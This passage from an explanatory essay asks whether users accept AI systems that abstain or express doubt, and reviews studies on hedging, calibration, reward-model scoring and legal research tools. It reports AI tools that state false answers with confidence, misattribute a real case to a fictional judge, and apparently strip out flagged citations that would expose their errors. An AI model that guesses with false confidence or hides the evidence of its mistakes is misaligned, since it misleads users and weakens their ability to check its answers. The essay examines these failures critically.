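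Whether users punish abstention also depends on how often the chatbot would have to abstain. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of SimpleQA, but those factual questions don't represent what people ask assistants, which includes requests like rewording an email that require no missing fact. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* describes this caution as part of the model's design, so OpenAI evidently accepted some commercial risk, though this doesn't show how users reacted. Non-responses fell in NewsGuard's audits, which fits Xing's prediction, but the addition of web search could also explain the fall.

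Xing's point about computing power applies to only some methods. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check at least doubles the work, because the model has to answer twice. Veselý and colleagues' score-based detector adds only milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues estimated their agent's chance of success before training it, so it needs no separate estimate when users ask questions. An agent that detects a hopeless search can also save money by stopping early.

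### Four things that "satisfaction" can mean

Companies use "satisfaction" to mean at least four things: a user's immediate rating, her clicks, whether she comes back, and whether she achieved what she set out to do. An answer can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the visitor to Eastmere asks on Saturday for a gluten-free bakery that opens on Sundays. One assistant invents a bakery, and another says it found none.

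| Measure | Invented bakery | Honest empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Probably high | Probably low |
| Click | None, since she has an address | None, unless the reply offers a link |
| Return visit | Depends on whether she blames the assistant | Depends on whether she expects better elsewhere |
| Outcome | A wasted trip | Time to make another plan |

Xing's argument is about return visits, but much of the available evidence is about immediate ratings and stated intentions, which researchers can collect in a single session. Return visits take longer to measure, and people also come back out of habit or because they have no alternative. Outcomes matter most to the user but are the hardest for an operator to observe, because its logs don't record that the user arrived at a locked door.

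Even measures of behaviour can disagree, as return visits and viewing time did in Zou and colleagues' test on a video service.

### Good abandonment

Clicks are especially hard to interpret because people sometimes leave a results page satisfied without clicking on anything, which researchers call good abandonment. Someone who searches for a bakery's opening hours and reads them in the text under the first link has no reason to click the link.

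*Why Don't You Click* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier search-log research that found a large share of abandoned searches were of this kind, especially on phones. It also cites figures showing that nearly 65% of Google searches in 2020 ended without a click, up from about 50% in 2019. These percentages include both satisfied and dissatisfied users.

In their own laboratory study, 18 students looked at search results one at a time and chose to click, skip or end the search. They later rated how useful each result had been. They left about 86% of the results unclicked, and most often rated these "not useful at all", followed by "very useful". The published averages imply that about 24% of the unclicked results were very useful, compared with about 29% of the clicked ones, so clicks were a weak indicator of whether a result was very useful.

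These percentages do not apply to ordinary searches. The researchers chose queries that had received no clicks in the original logs and whose results often made a click unnecessary. They also showed each result as a separate screenshot, so the students could not compare all the results on a page at once.

Other signals of good abandonment are imperfect too. In an earlier experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, a detector based on cursor movements and time spent had an F0.5 score of 0.505, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes false alarms more than misses. A detector based on page content scored 0.617. Ye and colleagues recorded the students' brain activity to improve on such signals, but a shop cannot do that with its customers.

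Empty answers make abandoned searches even harder to interpret. Suppose 80 people read "We list six bakeries in Eastmere. None of them has Sunday hours" and close the page. Fifty believe the message and make other plans, while 30 are annoyed and try another directory. The log records all 80 as abandoned searches. The page helped the 50 by ending a search that could not succeed, though strictly these are not examples of good abandonment, since they still have no bakery that opens on Sunday.

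If the directory shows weak results instead, 60 of the 100 may click on something, find it unsuitable and give up. A team that counts clicks would conclude that the weak results are better.

An operator can learn more by checking what people do next. If many immediately reword the query, they probably don't believe the empty answer or don't understand it. If they stop searching but return the following week with a new question, the empty answer probably didn't drive them away. If they never return, the operator would have to ask them why.

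### An experiment on expressed doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured both what people did and what they said. Their 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One had no AI system, and the other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four.

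In one of these three groups, the system never expressed doubt. In another, half of its replies began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the last, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which replies expressed doubt, so the wording did not indicate which answers were wrong. The rest of each reply was identical in all three groups.

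| | No AI | AI without doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers (behaviour) | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Same answer as the AI (behaviour) | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, 1–5 (stated) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy, 1–5 (stated) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Desire to use the AI, 1–5 (stated) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

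When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people's agreement with it, confidence in its answers and desire to use it fell significantly, and the number of correct answers rose significantly. Their belief that the system was trustworthy did not change significantly. Impersonal expressions of doubt had no significant effect compared with expressing no doubt.

The fall in the desire to use the system supports Xing. One participant in the first-person group called the system "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it. But the fall was about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and what participants said in this experiment did not always match what they did. They said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links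 as reading the sources.

The effect of doubt also depended on whether the answer was right. In the first-person group, doubt raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right. At those rates, expressing doubt raises overall accuracy if more than about 26% of the doubtful answers are wrong. For impersonal wording, the threshold is about 43%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions.

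### What an empty answer might have done

Kim and colleagues tested answers that expressed doubt rather than empty ones, but their group without AI gives some idea of what people do when they receive no answer. Participants in that group reported searching the internet themselves 93% of the time, compared with 19% in the group that saw confident AI answers.

When the system was wrong, people who saw its confident answer were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. When the system was right, people who saw its answer were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for those without AI. If people who received an empty answer behaved like those without AI, withholding a wrong answer would raise their accuracy by about 32 percentage points, and withholding a right one would lower it by about 11. The system should then answer only when its chance of being right is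 above about 75%, the same threshold as on a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 3 for a wrong one.

People without AI also took about half a minute less per question, despite searching more. That may not hold for harder tasks. Someone who expects an answer and gets none may also give up, whereas these participants were required and paid to answer every question.

The experiment lasted a single session. The system was right only half the time, which made expressions of doubt unusually valuable. But they were less informative because they appeared as often with right answers as with wrong ones. All participants were in the United States, and the researchers excluded 252 of the 656 completed responses under rules they had set in advance.

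### Confident errors and needless doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how trust changes over repeated use. In their game, an AI agent called Marvin gave the capitals of little-known countries, and half of its answers were wrong. Players could rely on an answer or choose to look it up later. They gained 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 for choosing to look it up.

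Each of the three versions had 25 players, who played 50 rounds and got feedback after each one. In the calibrated version, Marvin sounded sure when he was right and unsure when he was wrong. In the first 20 rounds, he sounded sure about five wrong answers in the overconfident version and unsure about five right answers in the underconfident version. All versions were calibrated for the last 30 rounds. Players' accuracy is the share of rounds in which they made the right choice.

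| Marvin's early mistakes | Accuracy in the first 20 rounds | Accuracy in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded sure about wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Sounded unsure about right answers | 66% | 98% |

With the calibrated Marvin, players averaged 97% over all 50 rounds.

Needless doubt therefore did more damage at first, but players recovered once it stopped. Confident errors had a lasting effect. In the last 30 rounds, Marvin was always right when he sounded confident and always wrong when he sounded doubtful, but players no longer fully trusted his wording and had become slightly more willing to rely on his doubtful answers.

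This result supports Xing's prediction about first impressions but casts doubt on the idea that confident guessing is the safer way to keep users' trust. A company that tests a cautious assistant for only a few days may see most of the loss and little of the benefit. But the game cannot show who would have left, because players could not switch to another assistant. Looking up an answer also took them no time, so the game understates how inconvenient abstaining is. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who were not trying.

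In a separate test, another 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's replies. They relied on a plain statement, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on a phrase expressing certainty. An assistant that leaves out its doubts therefore seems sure to many users.

### Why preference raters mark down doubt

Users' immediate reactions can also shape how assistants behave. In a common training method, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then train the assistant to write replies that the model scores highly.

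Zhou and colleagues gave a publicly available reward model 183 questions with replies that differed only in how sure they sounded. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82 and those expressing doubt −1.86. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to leave out expressions of doubt.

In the comparisons used to train the reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. The raters therefore preferred plain statements and disliked doubt, but did not favour confident language as such.

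The difference among the raters is small compared with the reward model's penalty. It may also have another cause, since a writer who doesn't know the answer is likely to write a reply that is worse as well as less certain. The reward model test avoided this problem by keeping the rest of each reply the same.

Raters give these ratings immediately and don't have to act on the answers. Someone comparing two replies about a bakery may prefer the one with an address, but she won't travel there and find out whether it's right. A company that trains its assistant on such choices rewards guessing, even if its real customers would prefer an honest empty answer.

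Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models fits this explanation. Models trained only on text, before any human feedback, expressed doubt more often than certainty, while models trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have changed their training since, so the results show how preference ratings can discourage doubt but not how much they do so now.

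### Legal research tools

Lawyers have strong reasons to prefer an empty answer to a wrong one, because a court may sanction them for relying on a false citation. At least one vendor, Casetext, has advertised abstention as a benefit. It said in 2023 that it required its assistant to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all", so it evidently did not expect lawyers to object to every empty answer.

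Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research tools and counted incomplete answers separately from false ones. They used about 200 questions, including bar exam questions, questions about recent changes in the law and questions with false premises. They put each response into one of three groups:

- accurate, if it was correct and cited a source that supported it;
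- incomplete, if it declined to answer or gave no supporting source;
- hallucinated, if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

The detailed results appear in their 2024 preprint of the same title. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those results. These columns count an incomplete answer as 0 and deduct 1 or 3 points for a hallucinated one.

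| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 48 | 14 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 9 | −57 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 3 | −31 |

Lexis+ AI ranks first under both penalties. Westlaw falls from second at a penalty of 1 to last at a penalty of 3. It drops below Practical Law at a penalty of about 1.4, where both tools already score below zero. By this scoring, a lawyer who considers errors harmful enough to prefer Practical Law to Westlaw would do better to use neither.

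Practical Law's many incomplete answers don't show that it was good at judging when to abstain. Of the questions it answered, it got about 54% right, compared with 56% for Westlaw and 79% for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues attribute its low response rate to its smaller collection. It searched only articles by its own team of lawyers, while the other two tools also searched court decisions and statutes, so many of the test questions couldn't be answered from its collection.

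The "incomplete" group also includes replies of different value. A lawyer may get a useful lead from a correct answer without a source, but only learns to look elsewhere from a plain refusal. If incomplete replies are worth more than 0, Practical Law gains the most because it gave the most of them. The grading is also somewhat uncertain. When a second person independently graded 48 of the responses, the labels matched in 85% of cases. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* puts Westlaw's rate of false answers slightly higher, at more than 34%, which does not change the ranking under either penalty.

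An example in the preprint shows how hard it can be to notice that a system should have said it found nothing. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case, with a real citation, that a different judge had decided. A truthful reply would have said that it had no record of a judge with that name. A lawyer who checked only whether the case existed would have missed the error.

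In other examples, Westlaw stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing its answer and left out any case with a warning flag. Such a filter would keep the false claim but remove the evidence of a problem, making the claim harder for the lawyer to check.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Practical Law. Longer answers contain more claims that could be false and take longer to check. They may look more thorough to a lawyer who rates them before checking.

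These products have changed since the tests in spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis launched its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and that Westlaw's current CoCounsel dates from August 2025. Both vendors disputed the study, and Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found a lower error rate. The ranking is therefore useful as an example of how to compare tools, but it doesn't show which one to buy today.

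Errors still cause harm. LLRX also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found that a brief relying on CoCounsel cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held the lawyer responsible for failing to check them. A lawyer who faces that risk might forgive an assistant for finding nothing, although one ruling does not show how often CoCounsel makes mistakes.

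### What makes an empty answer acceptable

Giving a true reason probably helps. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 102 of the 186 people who saw replies expressing uncertainty thought the system had been unable to answer, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few thought the company was avoiding liability or had forbidden the system to give medical advice. When a system gives no reason, users have to guess, and some mistake an abstention for a policy refusal.

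The reason given may also affect whom users blame. With first-person wording, 21% of participants attributed the doubt to the system's limits, compared with 7% for impersonal wording. This could explain why only first-person wording reduced the desire to use the system, though the experiment did not test that explanation. The finding does not justify a company blaming the evidence when its own search has failed. No group in the experiment received an empty answer with a reason, so the benefit of adding one is an inference.

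The advice to offer a next step comes mostly from designers. Baymard recommends it after watching shoppers get stuck on empty pages. This shows that shoppers need help, but not what kind works. Kim and colleagues found that people were already inclined to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of doubtful answers and 23% of the others. A link to a better source might save them some of that searching.

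Xing assumes that people will accept an empty answer only if it is rare. The experiments suggest that the accuracy of a system's doubts matters as well as their frequency. In the calibrated version, Marvin sounded unsure about half of his answers, and after about 20 rounds players had learned to use his doubts almost perfectly. They might still have found him tiresome, but the researchers did not report asking them. Even a few "I don't know" replies could persuade users that an assistant isn't trying if the answers are on the first page of an ordinary search.

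It seems reasonable that people accept more empty answers when a mistake could be serious. Zhou and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold for confident language in critical tasks than in entertainment, but they did not test this. Kim and colleagues used only medical questions, so they could not compare reactions at high and low stakes, and their participants were not asking about their own health.

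A company could test all these conditions by randomly assigning its users either an assistant that abstains or one that always answers. If 60% of users normally return within a month, detecting a change of one percentage point would require about 38,000 users in each group, by a standard rule of thumb. If only one user in ten ever asks a question that would produce an empty answer, the effect on the whole group is a tenth as large, and the test would require a hundred times as many users. The company can avoid this by running its detector for both groups and comparing only the users whose questions would have triggered an empty answer.
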